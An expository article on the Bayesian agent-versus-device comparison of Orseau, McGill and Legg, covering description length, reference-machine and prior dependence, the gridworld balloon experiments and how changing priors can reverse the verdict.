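# Agent-versus-device model comparison and its dependence on the reference machine and the prior

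## Explaining behaviour by goals or by rules, and measuring simplicity in bits

Agent-versus-device model comparison uses only a system's behaviour to estimate the probability that the system is an agent. It compares two kinds of description. A *device* description gives a rule that maps the system's past inputs and outputs directly to its next output. An *agent* description names a goal and an environment, and predicts outputs that serve the goal best, or nearly best, in that environment. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) formulated this comparison using Bayes' rule, with simpler descriptions given more weight at the start. Simplicity has to be measured in some language, and a description that is short in one language may be long in another.

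Whether a system has a goal matters because a goal helps to predict what the system will do in situations where nobody has observed it. Artificial intelligence is currently the pressing case. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the subject, treats the safety of an AI agent as dependent on its goals and beliefs, and describes talking about goals as an increasingly useful way to predict what such agents will do. The method applies to anything with inputs and outputs, and the idea behind it goes back several decades.

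### Two stances and three systems

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett puts the *design stance* between these two. Someone who takes it predicts that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven because its makers built it to ring when set. Orseau and colleagues leave the design stance aside.

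They use three examples from Dennett's writings to show how the other two compete. The simplest is a falling stone, which follows a parabola. Newton's laws yield the parabola directly. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground adds nothing to them, and it doesn't explain the parabola, because many other paths also end at the ground.

A thermostat is harder to classify. Its behaviour can be described by a rule, "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating", or by a goal, "Keep the temperature close to the setting". The two descriptions are about equally long and lead to much the same predictions, which is why Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case.

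Their game-playing example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network maps the position on the board directly to a move, so it is as purely reactive as the thermostat, and it plays well even without the search through future positions that the full program adds. A description of it as a device would consist mostly of a very long list of numerical weights in no apparent order, while the goal, winning at go, takes a few words to state. So the intentional stance may suit a system even if nothing inside it plans ahead. The method compares how simple the two descriptions are, and the mechanism affects the comparison only through the behaviour it produces.

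Dennett imagines enriching the thermostat step by step, giving it an eye that recognises shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to choose a boiler fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. He uses the example to discuss what the thermostat's internal states are about, but the additions also affect description length. Each one lengthens the rule from inputs to outputs, while the goal of a warm room stays about as short as it was. This might break a near tie between the two descriptions in favour of the agent, though a full agent description would also have to cover a richer environment.

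The comparison has to rely on description length because fit alone cannot separate agents from devices. Dennett noticed that one could credit the lectern in his lecture room with the belief that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there, and so correctly predict that it would not move. He replied that these attributions add no predictive power, since the observer already knew what the lectern would do and chose the desires to match. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that for every deterministic system, meaning one whose outputs never depend on chance, there is an environment and a goal for which the system's behaviour is the single best possible. In their view, this calls into question whether one can tell agents from non-agents even in principle. A measure of simplicity could make Dennett's reply quantitative,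 because a goal made to match a behaviour has to contain that behaviour in some form and so should save no bits.

### Policies, utility functions and the "Why?" game

A system's *policy* is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, after every possible history of inputs and outputs, including histories that never occur. A *utility function* assigns scores to histories or states. From here on, "goal" means a utility function.

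A woman walks to work and carries an umbrella whenever rain is forecast. Her policy covers every forecast and every kind of morning, including mornings when the umbrella is missing. One utility function that would explain the policy scores each day 1 if she arrives dry and 0 if she arrives wet. Under that function, staying dry is a *terminal goal*, which she pursues for its own sake, and having the umbrella is an *instrumental goal*, which she pursues only because it helps keep her dry. If a neighbour offers her a lift from door to door, she can leave the umbrella at home without lowering her score.

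Dennett draws much the same distinction with his "Why?" game. The woman can give a further reason for wanting the umbrella, but she normally has none for wanting comfort, food or the absence of pain, and nobody expects one. Those desires end the game, while others are desires for the best means to something else. But an observer who has only her behaviour to go on cannot ask her why. A different utility function, which values carrying an umbrella on wet days for its own sake, predicts the same conduct on every morning when she walks. The two functions' predictions differ only on an unusual morning, such as the one with the lift.

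### From odds to bits

Bayes' rule tells an observer how to revise probabilities when data arrive. For two classes of hypotheses it takes this form:

P(agent | data) / P(device | data) = [P(agent) / P(device)] × [P(data | agent) / P(data | device)]

The left side is the *posterior odds*. The first factor on the right is the odds before any data, which Orseau and colleagues set to one, giving each class a probability of one half. The second factor compares how probable the data were under each class. Since a class contains many hypotheses, its prediction is a *mixture*, the average of its members' predictions weighted by their prior probabilities.

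In an invented example of this averaging, a small robot passes through ten different junctions, once each, and turns left or right at every one. The device class contains all 2^10, or 1,024, tables that list a turn for each junction, with equal prior weight. Only one table matches the robot's ten turns, so the class gives the data a probability of 1/1,024. The agent class contains two goals, each with weight 1/2, which are to reach the charger or the window by a shortest route. Some of the robot's turns lead away from the window, so that goal gives the data a probability of zero. At seven junctions, the robot takes the only turn that lies on a shortest route to the charger. At the other three, both turns are equally good, so an agent with no preference between them would make the same choices as the robot with probability 1/8. The average for the agent class is half of 1/8, or 1/16.

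The odds are then 1/16 to 1/1,024, which is 64 to 1 in favour of "agent", or a probability of about 98.5 per cent. The table fits the data perfectly and the charger goal does not, and "agent" still wins, because the device class spread its weight over a thousand possibilities and the agent class over two. Nobody had to add a penalty for complexity by hand. (The sum does leave out the map of the junctions and the work of finding shortest routes, as if both came free.)

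The same calculation is simpler in bits. Suppose we send a record of the turns to someone who knows both classes. Using a table takes 10 bits, to pick one out of 1,024. Using a goal takes 4 bits, 1 to pick one of the two goals and 3 to report the three free choices. The difference is 6 bits, which corresponds to posterior odds of 2^6, or 64, to 1. This difference, the base-two logarithm of the posterior odds, is the *margin* of the verdict.

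The two sums agree because of a general correspondence between code lengths and probabilities, which Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in detail in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*. In a *prefix code*, no code word is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where one word stops. This limits how many words can be short. If the lengths are l₁, l₂ and so on, the sum of 2^(−l) over all the words cannot exceed 1, so a one-bit word uses half of the available total and a two-bit word a quarter. For outcomes of known probability, the Shannon-Fano code gives an outcome of probability p a word of about log₂(1/p) bits, and never more than one bit above that. No prefix code can have an average word length below the average of log₂(1/p). Conversely, any prefix code whose sum is exactly 1 defines a probability of 2^(−l) for each outcome.

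A *negative log-likelihood*, the usual score for how badly a hypothesis predicted the data, is therefore a code length, the number of bits the data would take in the code that suits the hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues report their scores in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits, so a lead of 10 nats is 14.4 bits, or odds of about 22,000 to 1.

### Description length and the reference machine

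The robot's tables and goals came in two short lists, so equal weights within each list seemed natural enough. An observer who allows for every rule and goal a computer could work out has infinitely many hypotheses, so equal weights are impossible. The usual solution is to weight each hypothesis by the length of the shortest program for it.

Measuring simplicity in bits requires a computer on which to run programs. A *universal Turing machine* is an idealised computer that can imitate any other, given a description of it. The *reference machine* is the universal Turing machine an observer chooses for counting bits; for most purposes one can think of it as a programming language. The *description length* of an object x on a machine U, written K_U(x) and also known as Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes U produce x and halt. The object may be a string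 of digits or a function, such as a device's rule or a utility function.

Regular objects have short descriptions even when they are enormous. One fixed program prints as many binary digits of π as the user asks for, so describing the first billion digits takes only that program plus the number one billion, which takes about 41 bits in the standard code that Grünwald and Vitányi use. Most objects can't be shortened much. A prefix code allows at most 2^m programs of m bits or fewer, so at most one string in 1,024 of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more. No program can compute description length in general, so practical versions of the method use restricted classes or approximations.

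The *universal prior* gives each computable hypothesis h a weight of about 2^(−K(h)), so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) present this as reconciling Occam's preference for the simpler theory with Epicurus's advice to keep every theory consistent with the observations, since no weight is zero. Ray Solomonoff built a general theory of prediction on this kind of weighting in 1964. Orseau and colleagues propose the universal prior as the ideal choice for devices and suggest that it could also be used for goals.

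All of this depends on U. The standard reassurance is the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The constant depends on the two machines and not on x. Grünwald and Vitányi explain why using LISP and Java. One can write a LISP program that translates Java into LISP. Adding that translator to the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x that is longer than the Java program only by a fixed amount. A translator in the other direction gives the reverse bound. The *translation constant* c therefore depends on the lengths of the translators. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) notes that, because of the theorem, it is common to drop the label U and speak of *the* complexity of an object.

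Ignoring the additive constant is harmless for much of the theory. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) points out that many results about description length hold whatever bounded amount is added to it, though some depend on the choice of universal machine. But the constant can matter when judging one system from one stretch of behaviour. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes in passing that a shift of c bits in a description length becomes a factor of up to 2^c in a prior weight. For 20 bits, that is a factor of up to about a million. When there is little data, c may exceed every description length being compared. The robot's record took 4 or 10 bits, whereas even a 100-bit program for translating between machines would be very small.

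The theorem still allows extreme cases. For any string, however complex on U, some other universal machine gives it a description length of 1. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a philosophical nuisance that only perversely designed machines produce, and they add that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. Orseau and colleagues likewise expect the observer's initial bias to fade quickly as the record grows. But these claims are about predicting the next output, while the agent-or-device question is about whether a goal or a rule explains the behaviour. If a rule and a goal yield exactly the same policy, they always predict the same outputs, so further data cannot change the odds between them.

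Writers also disagree about how objective explanations by goals can be. Dennett held that we are free to choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that the facts about its success are perfectly objective. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can read a goal into any system, even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees. They regard any principle for separating meaningful goals from empty ones, such as Occam's razor, as a further, arbitrary commitment.

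Suppose an observer counts bits in a language that happens to have a two-bit name for the one table that matches the robot's turns, and that treats the two goals as before. The table's weight rises from 1/1,024 to 1/4, and the odds change from 64 to 1 for "agent" to at least 4 to 1 for "device", even though the robot makes the same turn at every junction. This raises the question of which verdicts stay the same when the prior or the reference machine changes.

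## How the agent-or-device probability is computed

The robot's ten turns were easy to score because each class was a short list. Orseau and colleagues set up the same calculation for any system that receives one input and returns one output at each time step. The input at step t is x_t, and the output is y_t, which belongs to a finite set Y. Below, x and y without a subscript stand for the whole record of inputs and outputs. The comparison uses one number from each class, the probability of y given x, so neither class has to predict the inputs.

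### The device mixture

A device d is a function that takes the history so far and returns a probability for every possible next output. To score it, the observer multiplies together the probabilities that it gave to the outputs that actually occurred. The product is d(y | x). Each device also has a prior weight w_d, and the weights add up to 1. The device mixture is

M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d × d(y | x),

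where Σ_d means the sum over all devices in the class.

No term in the sum is negative, so the mixture gives the record a probability of at least w_d × d(y | x) for every device d. In bits, the mixture's score is at most log₂(1/w_d) worse than that device's own score. If the right device has a prior weight of one in a thousand, not knowing which device is right worsens the score by at most ten bits, however long the record is.

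The definition does not specify what the class contains. It could contain decision trees, neural networks, or every computable device. In the last case, the weights could come from a universal prior or from a variant that takes computing time into account.

### Turning a goal into predictions

Modeling a system as an agent takes more work than modeling it as a device, because a utility function predicts behavior only when combined with an environment and a way of choosing actions.

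The environment, μ, gives the probability of each next input after any history and action. The utility function, u, gives every history a score between 0 and 1, and the agent collects a score at each step. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later scores count for less. The value of taking action y after history h is then

V(h, y) = E_x [ u(hyx) + γ × E_y′ V(hyx, y′) ].

Here hyx is the history h followed by the action y and the next input x. E_x is the average over the inputs that μ makes possible, and E_y′ is the average over the actions that the agent's policy might choose next. So the value of an action is its expected immediate score plus the discounted value of what follows. The set Y*_t contains the actions with the highest value at step t, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards.

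A perfect agent always picks from Y*_t, with equal probability if there are ties. To allow for imperfect ones, Orseau and colleagues add an error rate, ε (epsilon). The agent's probability of choosing y_t is

- (1 − ε) / |Y*_t| if y_t is one of the best actions,
- ε / (|Y| − |Y*_t|) if it is not,

where the vertical bars count the members of a set. All mistakes are therefore equally likely. This is a slight variation on the *ε-greedy* policy common in reinforcement learning, in which the random choice can also land on a best action by luck. Ruling that out makes the next step easier.

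The observer doesn't know ε, and so averages over every value from 0 to 1 with equal weight. Suppose the system took a best action at T⁺ of its T steps and some other action at the remaining T⁻. The average has an exact solution:

∫₀¹ (1 − ε)^(T⁺) × ε^(T⁻) dε = 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, T⁺)],

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. In effect, the observer treats every count of best actions, from none to all T, as equally likely in advance. That gives each count a probability of 1/(T + 1), which the formula divides equally among the possible orders. With the ties and the choice among wrong actions put back in, the probability of the record for goal u is

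π_u(y | x) = [product of 1/|Y*_k| over the steps with a best action] × [product of 1/(|Y| − |Y*_k|) over the other steps] × 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, T⁺)].

Over ten steps with four possible actions each, exactly one of them best, a record with no mistakes gets a probability of 1/11. One mistake lowers it to 1/330, because the mistake could have been any of three wrong actions at any of ten steps. With five mistakes, the probability is about 1 in 674,000, still higher than the 1 in 1,048,576 from choosing actions uniformly at random. With seven mistakes, it is lower than under random choice.

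Weighting all values of ε equally gives an error rate of 0.99 as much weight as one of 0.01, so the class of "agents" for a goal oddly includes systems that almost always avoid the best action. For example, a system that consistently avoided a balloon could still count to some degree as an agent whose goal was the balloon.

The agent mixture, M_g, averages over goals as M_d averages over devices:

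M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u × π_u(y | x).

Orseau and colleagues suggest equal weights for a finite list of goals. The sum runs over utility functions only. The environment μ is the same in every term and has no weight of its own, so describing it adds no penalty.

### The posterior

The last step combines the two mixtures with equal weight:

M_s(y | x) = ½ M_d(y | x) + ½ M_g(y | x).

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is half of M_g divided by the whole of M_s. The halves cancel, which leaves

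P(agent | y, x) = M_g(y | x) / [M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x)].

The probability of "device" has M_d in the numerator instead, and the two probabilities add up to 1. The same calculation gives a posterior for each hypothesis. For example, the posterior probability of a particular device d is ½ × w_d × d(y | x) / M_s(y | x). The observer therefore learns which goal or rule is most likely, as well as which class.

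In psychology, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) had already sketched a similar comparison in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They modelled how people infer a moving figure's goal, and told their participants to assume that the figure had one. In their discussion, they proposed a two-level model to drop that assumption. The upper level would choose between intentional, inanimate, and animate but unintentional motion, and the lower level would choose a specific explanation of that kind. The 2018 definition has only two classes, so it assigns an agent-or-device probability even to a record that fits neither.

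### A maze with four balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a yellow triangle in a *gridworld*, a maze of square cells. The triangle can move up, down, left or right unless a wall is in the way, and the maze contains a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. The experimenter decides the triangle's moves.

The agent class has four goals, one per balloon, each with a weight of 1/4. Under each goal, reaching its balloon earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The discount makes arriving sooner worth more, so the best actions follow a shortest path to the balloon. The planner computes these actions from the whole map and the triangle's exact position.

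A device has much less information. Its input is the kind of cell directly ahead in the direction of its last move (wall, empty, or one of the four balloons), and it also stores that move. Six kinds of cell and four last moves make 24 contexts, and a deterministic device assigns one of four moves to each, so there are 4^24 possible rules, or about 2.8 × 10^14. One of these rules makes the triangle follow walls by going straight until there is a wall ahead and then turning.

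Devices can also be unreliable. Each context has its own unknown probabilities for the four moves, and the observer averages over all possible values with equal weight. The result is again exact:

M_d(y | x) = product over contexts c of (A − 1)! × (T_c,1! × … × T_c,A!) / (T_c + A − 1)!

A is the number of actions, here 4. T_c is the number of visits to context c, and T_c,i is the number of those visits on which the triangle took action i. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.

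Equivalently, if the triangle has been in a context n times and made a certain move on k of them, the probability that it makes that move next time is (k + 1)/(n + 4). In one run, the triangle moved up and met a wall four times, and each time it then moved right. The probabilities of those four moves to the right are 1/4, 2/5, 3/6 and 4/7, and their product is 1/35, compared with 1/256 for four random moves. A context that the triangle never visits contributes a factor of 1, so the unused part of the table doesn't affect the score.

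### The scores

The table gives each trajectory's negative log-likelihood in nats, so lower is better, and the margin in bits.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 28.1 bits | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 9.9 bits | agent |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 16.6 bits | agent |
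| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 36.7 bits | device |
| Changing goals, with the switching prior | 64.49 | 30.30 | 49.3 bits | agent |
| Changing goals, without it | 64.49 | 92.14 | 39.9 bits | device |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 3.6 bits | device |

Orseau and colleagues also print the negative logarithm of each posterior. For the losing class, this should almost equal the difference between the two scores, but it doesn't in the circles and walls rows. The circles row has 19.40 where subtraction gives 19.47, probably because the device score is misprinted. A triangle circling on open floor meets four contexts, and over 25 steps it would visit three of them six times and one seven times. With those counts, the formula gives a device score of 18.08, which fits the printed posterior exactly. The walls row has 17.24 where subtraction gives 25.46, and the paper doesn't show which of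 the three numbers is wrong. If 17.24 is right, the margin is 24.9 bits and the result is still "device".

A system that picks each of the four moves with equal probability has a negative log probability of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, per step, which comes to 34.66 nats over the 25 steps of the circling run. The agent mixture scored 37.48 nats, so the balloon goals predicted the moves worse than random choice did. The device mixture scored about half as much as the random mover, or 26 bits. Naming one move for each of four contexts takes only 8 of those bits. The other 18 come from not knowing in advance that the triangle would make the same move every time in a given context.

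Apart from the random run, the run to the magenta balloon has the smallest margin, with odds of about 940 to 1. A simple rule also predicts much of a direct route, because the triangle mostly keeps moving in the same direction. The agent's score of 11.31 nats is about what a 19-step path with no errors would get if two moves were equally good at ten of the steps. In that case, 1.39 nats would come from picking one of four goals, 3.00 from the unknown error rate and 6.93 from the ties.

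The slow route to the blue balloon took 66 steps, although the shortest route takes 36, and "agent" was still judged more probable than "device". In a maze like this, a best move brings the triangle one step closer, while a mistake either takes it one step further away or leaves it in place against a wall. The 30 extra steps therefore correspond to between 15 and 30 mistakes, so at least 36 of the 66 moves were best moves. A random mover would rarely do so well. Orseau and colleagues explain that this balloon is hard to reach, which offsets the detours.

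Both mixtures predict the random run worse than a model that gives every move an equal chance, which has a loss of 137.24 nats on the 99 moves in the counts published by Orseau and colleagues. The posterior is still 92 per cent for "device", because the formula divides all the probability between the two classes. The device class includes a device with equal probabilities for all moves, but the device mixture also spreads its weight over many other possibilities, which makes its loss 4.4 nats higher. A high probability of "device" may therefore simply mean that the goal mixture predicted the moves even worse.

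### When the goal changes

Orseau and colleagues wanted a system to count as an agent even if its goal changes, as when a person sets off for one place and then changes their mind. Baker and colleagues showed people animations of figures moving towards marked points in a small maze and asked which point each figure was heading for. In the model that best matched people's answers in two of the three experiments, the goal could change with a fixed probability after every move.

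They took the method from data compression. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*, combined several predictive models by averaging over sequences of models, so that a different one could take over at any point. The *switching prior* in the maze does this with goals. If w_u,t is the weight of goal u at step t, then the next weight is

w_u,t+1 = [t/(t + 1)] × (w_u,t after an ordinary Bayesian update) + [1/(t + 1)] × w_u,1.

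At step t, a share 1/(t + 1) of the weight returns to the starting weights, and the rest carries over. A goal with low weight can therefore regain it quickly if the triangle turns towards its balloon. Because the share shrinks as t grows, changes of goal become less likely over time.

Under this prior, the loss is small for an agent that never changes its goal. The probability of keeping the goal is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The product of these probabilities after t steps is 1/(t + 1), so the loss is at most log(t + 1). Veness and colleagues proved that for a sequence with m changes among N models over n steps, the extra loss is at most (m + 1) × (log₂ N + log₂ n) bits. For one change among four goals over 60 steps, that is at most 16 bits.

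The exact average over ε doesn't combine well with switching, so Orseau and colleagues replaced it with an average over 50 evenly spaced error rates from 0 to 1, each weighted 1/50. They applied the switching prior to only one trajectory and report that it makes little difference for the others.

In that trajectory the triangle appears to head for one balloon (blue, according to most of the paper's description) but turns towards the green one before it arrives. Early on, the posterior rules out magenta but does not distinguish among the other three. After the turn it is uncertain again, until the triangle passes the entrance to the middle corridor and green becomes clearly the most probable goal. Without goal switching, no single goal explains the whole path and "device" is favoured by 39.9 bits, whereas with switching "agent" is favoured by 49.3 bits. This 89-bit swing comes from changing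 the prior only on the agent side, as the device class had no matching option to change its rule halfway.

### What the experimenter chose

The verdicts agree with what most people would probably say about these paths, which shows that the formulas can produce sensible answers. This agreement is weaker evidence that the formulas would classify an unfamiliar system correctly. A person steered the triangle, so there is no independent fact about whether it was an agent, and Orseau and colleagues leave a comparison with human judgments for later work. Methods that try to separate agents from non-agents must start with well-defined classes of each, as McGregor and colleagues point out, and here people supplied both classes.

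The most obvious modelling choice is the set of four goals. Orseau and colleagues discuss whether the wall-following triangle might have the goal of avoiding walls, and conclude that a simple rule makes that goal unnecessary. But avoiding walls wasn't among the four goals, so the agent score of 45.55 measures only how badly the balloon goals explain the path. An avoid-walls goal would probably have lost to the device explanation as well. On open floor, three or four moves avoid a wall equally well, so the goal would predict very little about which one the triangle makes. The list also left out trivial goals, which every action satisfies.

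The choice of device contexts matters just as much. Suppose a device's context included the cell ahead but not its last move. The circling triangle would then have the same context at every step, an empty cell ahead, and it moves in all four directions about equally often. With counts of 6, 6, 6 and 7, the device formula gives 37.84 nats. The agent score is 37.48, so the verdict would change to "agent", with a probability of 59 per cent, even though the triangle's movements are the same.

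The comparison also gives the planner the whole map without counting the bits needed to describe it, while a device gets only one cell at a time. Describing an arbitrary pattern of walls on a ten-by-ten grid takes 100 bits, ten times the margin for the magenta run. The general definition allows an agent to start with an uncertain model of its environment and learn from experience, but the agents in the maze started with full knowledge of it.

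### Is a device a physical description?

Devices look more like the design stance, although Orseau and colleagues present them as the formal counterpart of the physical stance. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) takes the design stance towards a chess-playing computer by following the instructions in its program. A table of contexts and moves is a small program, and it contains nothing about what the triangle is made of.

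The match isn't perfect, since a design in Dennett's sense divides a system into parts that each have a function, and the table has no such parts. The name given to the class doesn't affect the scores, but it does affect what the verdict means. "Agent" means that a goal predicted the behaviour better than a compact rule did, and a full physical description would be much easier to beat. Dennett thought that predicting the chess computer's moves from physics would be possible in principle, but pointless and enormously laborious.

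### Weak players and random mistakes

A more serious objection concerns the error rate. An average chess player is trying to win, yet will lose to a grandmaster almost every time. The method can call such a player an agent only by treating every departure from the best move as a random mistake, but weak players' mistakes aren't uniformly random. With 30 legal moves and one best move, the formula makes giving away the queen as likely as a slightly passive pawn move.

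This can distort the odds considerably. Identifying one wrong move out of 29 takes 4.9 bits. If a player's mistakes nearly always fall among three tempting moves, a model that captures this pattern can identify each one in only 1.6 bits. Over a game with 20 mistakes, the difference is about 65 bits, more than any margin in the maze. Those extra bits all count against "agent", so a device class that could describe the pattern of mistakes might come out as more probable.

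Maia-2, a chess model that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating, provides evidence that mistakes do follow patterns. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which the model's top prediction is a serious blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. In 93.6 per cent of them, the weak player's predicted move failed to deal with at least one definable feature of the position, such as a threat to a piece, that the strong player's predicted move handled. They selected these positions for the contrast, so the figure doesn't describe chess in general. But such positions couldn't exist under the ε-greedy formula, because it gives every wrong move the same probability, so no particular blunder can be the single most likely move.

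Some human error looks like chance. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that the same amateur won't always make the same decision in the same position, which keeps the accuracy of any prediction well below 100 per cent. So a model of weak players needs some randomness, as well as a better account of where they make mistakes.

The agents in Baker and colleagues' model choose actions by a *softmax*, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, so serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. This would make losing the queen less probable than the passive pawn move. But the best move is still always the most probable, so the rule doesn't explain the blunders that Maia-2 predicts.

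To explain a player's blunders, we have to suppose that the player misjudges the position. Dennett's version of the intentional stance allows for this because it judges rationality relative to the information the system has, including misinformation. The 2018 definition could represent a mistaken player through an environment μ that differs from the real one. But M_g assigns weights only to goals, so it doesn't penalize the bits needed to specify a false μ. An observer who could choose a false μ to suit each blunder could therefore make almost any record of moves look like the work of an agent.

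## Changing the prior while the data stay the same

To calculate the probability of "agent" from the formulas, an observer has to choose the prior odds between the two classes, the list of goals, a prior on the agent's error rate, the contexts a device can tell apart, and a prior on the device's moves in each context. None of these choices involves a universal machine or a programming language, but any of them can change the verdict. A system much simpler than the maze is enough to show this.

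### A walk down a corridor

A triangle takes T steps down a corridor. At each step it could make any of four moves, and it always goes forward. One balloon lies ahead and three lie behind, so there are four possible goals, each with a weight of 1/4. The device class has a single context, so a device is a set of four fixed probabilities, one per move.

Under the goal ahead, going forward is always the one best move, and averaging over the unknown error rate gives the record a probability of 1/(T + 1). The three goals behind turn every step into a mistake and contribute almost nothing. The agent mixture therefore gives the record a probability of about

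1 / [4(T + 1)].

For devices, Orseau and colleagues put equal prior weight on every set of move probabilities. When the triangle always makes the same move in a single context, their formula becomes

6 / [(T + 1)(T + 2)(T + 3)].

This uniform prior is a *Dirichlet prior* with parameter a = 1. A Dirichlet prior with parameter a has the same effect as having already seen each of the four moves a times, so after k steps, all forward, the probability of another step forward is (k + a)/(k + 4a). If a is 1/4 (the *quarter prior* from here on), this fraction becomes (k + 1/4)/(k + 1), and the probability of the whole record is the product of these fractions for k from 0 to T − 1.

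After ten steps, the agent mixture gives the record a probability of 0.0227. The device mixture gives it 0.0035 under the uniform prior and 0.0486 under the quarter prior. An observer therefore assigns "agent" a probability of 0.87 under the uniform prior and 0.32 under the quarter prior. The table also includes two intermediate priors and longer walks.

| Device prior | P(agent), 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
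|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 (uniform) | 0.87 | 0.998 | 0.99998 |
| a = 1/2 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| a = 1/3 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| a = 1/4 (quarter) | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

More data make both observers more confident, in opposite directions.

Statisticians have recommended the quarter prior for reasons unrelated to agency. *Overall Objective Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2015) looks for a single prior that gives sensible estimates for all the probabilities in a table at once. For m categories it recommends a value of a of roughly 1/m, which is 1/4 for four moves. The paper gives an example with 1,000 categories and three observations, two in one category and one in another. A prior with a = 1/2 leaves those two categories with a combined probability of only 0.008, because it adds half an imaginary observation to each of the 998 empty ones. The paper calls the uniform prior even worse.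 This recommendation makes the quarter prior a respectable choice, but not necessarily the right one for judging agency, because the paper is concerned with estimation and the problem is much milder with only four categories.

### Why the extra steps don't settle it

Both classes contain the same successful predictor, either as a device that always goes forward or as an agent that wants the balloon ahead and never errs. No data can separate these two, so the scores differ only in how much each mixture loses before most of its weight is on that predictor.

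That loss depends on how much prior weight lies close to the perfect predictor. Devices that go forward at least 99 per cent of the time have one millionth of the device weight under the uniform prior and about 0.95 per cent under the quarter prior, which puts more weight on lopsided devices. In the agent class, error rates below 1 per cent have 1 per cent of the weight, and a quarter of that, 0.25 per cent, belongs to agents whose goal is ahead.

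As the walk gets longer, only predictors ever closer to perfect still fit the record well, and the weight on such predictors shrinks at a different rate in each mixture. On a long walk, each doubling of the number of steps lowers the log-probability that the agent mixture gives the record by about 1 bit. The device mixture loses about 3a bits per doubling, which is 3 bits under the uniform prior and three quarters of a bit under the quarter prior. In the long run, the comparison therefore favors the agent if a is above 1/3 and the device if a is below 1/3. At exactly 1/3, the device mixture gives the record a probability of 1/(3T + 1), and the probability of "agent" approaches 3/7.

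The same change of prior would also affect the maze scores. For the circling run, the quarter prior would lower the recomputed device score from 18.08 nats to 10.70. That improvement of 7.4 nats is larger than the 6.85 nats by which "agent" beat "device" on the run to the magenta balloon. Whether "agent" would still score better on the magenta run under the quarter prior depends on how often the triangle met each context, and Orseau and colleagues give those counts only for the random run.

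An observer can sharpen the agent's error prior in the same way. Each move is either a best move or a mistake, so the 1/m rule suggests a = 1/2 for each outcome. This gives more prior weight to agents with very low error rates. With this prior on errors and the quarter prior on devices, the probability of "agent" is 0.48 after ten steps, 0.62 after 100 and 0.74 after 1,000. Applying the rule to both classes therefore eventually favours "agent" again, whereas applying it only to devices favoured "device".

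The prior odds between the classes are the easiest choice to deal with, because they multiply the result by a fixed factor. After ten steps with the uniform device prior, the evidence favours "agent" by 6.5 to 1, so only someone who initially gave "agent" a probability below about 13 per cent would end up with "device". Statisticians call this ratio of the two mixtures the *Bayes factor*. Reporting it separately lets readers use their own prior odds, but not their own priors on errors or moves, which are already included in the mixtures.

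### Too many goals, too many contexts

Suppose there are N balloons, one ahead of the triangle and the rest behind it, and the triangle takes ten steps towards the one ahead. Under the uniform prior, the odds of "agent" against "device" are then 26 to N. They are 6.5 to 1 with four balloons and even with 26. With 100 balloons the probability of "agent" is 0.21, and it approaches zero as N grows, even though the triangle's steps are the same in every case.

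The statistician M. S. Bartlett pointed out a similar effect in 1957, which Lovric (2025) reconstructs in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*. An observer compares the hypothesis that some quantity has one exact value with the hypothesis that it lies somewhere in an interval. Widening the interval spreads the same prior weight over more values that fit badly, so the average fit of the interval hypothesis falls. As the width goes to infinity with the data held fixed, the probability of the exact value goes to 1, which Bartlett called a "silly answer". Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, a standard review of the subject, conclude that a very wide prior, chosen to be uninformative, forces the result towards the exact hypothesis.

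Prior weight on goals that don't fit the data dilutes the agent class, regardless of how many goals are listed. If 50 of the 100 balloons lay ahead, the odds for "agent" after ten steps would be 13 to 1, higher than with the original four balloons.

A longer walk can make up for a long list of goals. Picking one goal out of 100 takes 6.6 bits, however long the walk is. Under the uniform device prior, the two classes are level after 22 steps, and "agent" leads from then on. Under the quarter prior, "agent" falls behind in the long run, however short the list is. Even if the balloon ahead were the only goal on the list, "agent" would lead for only about the first 170 steps.

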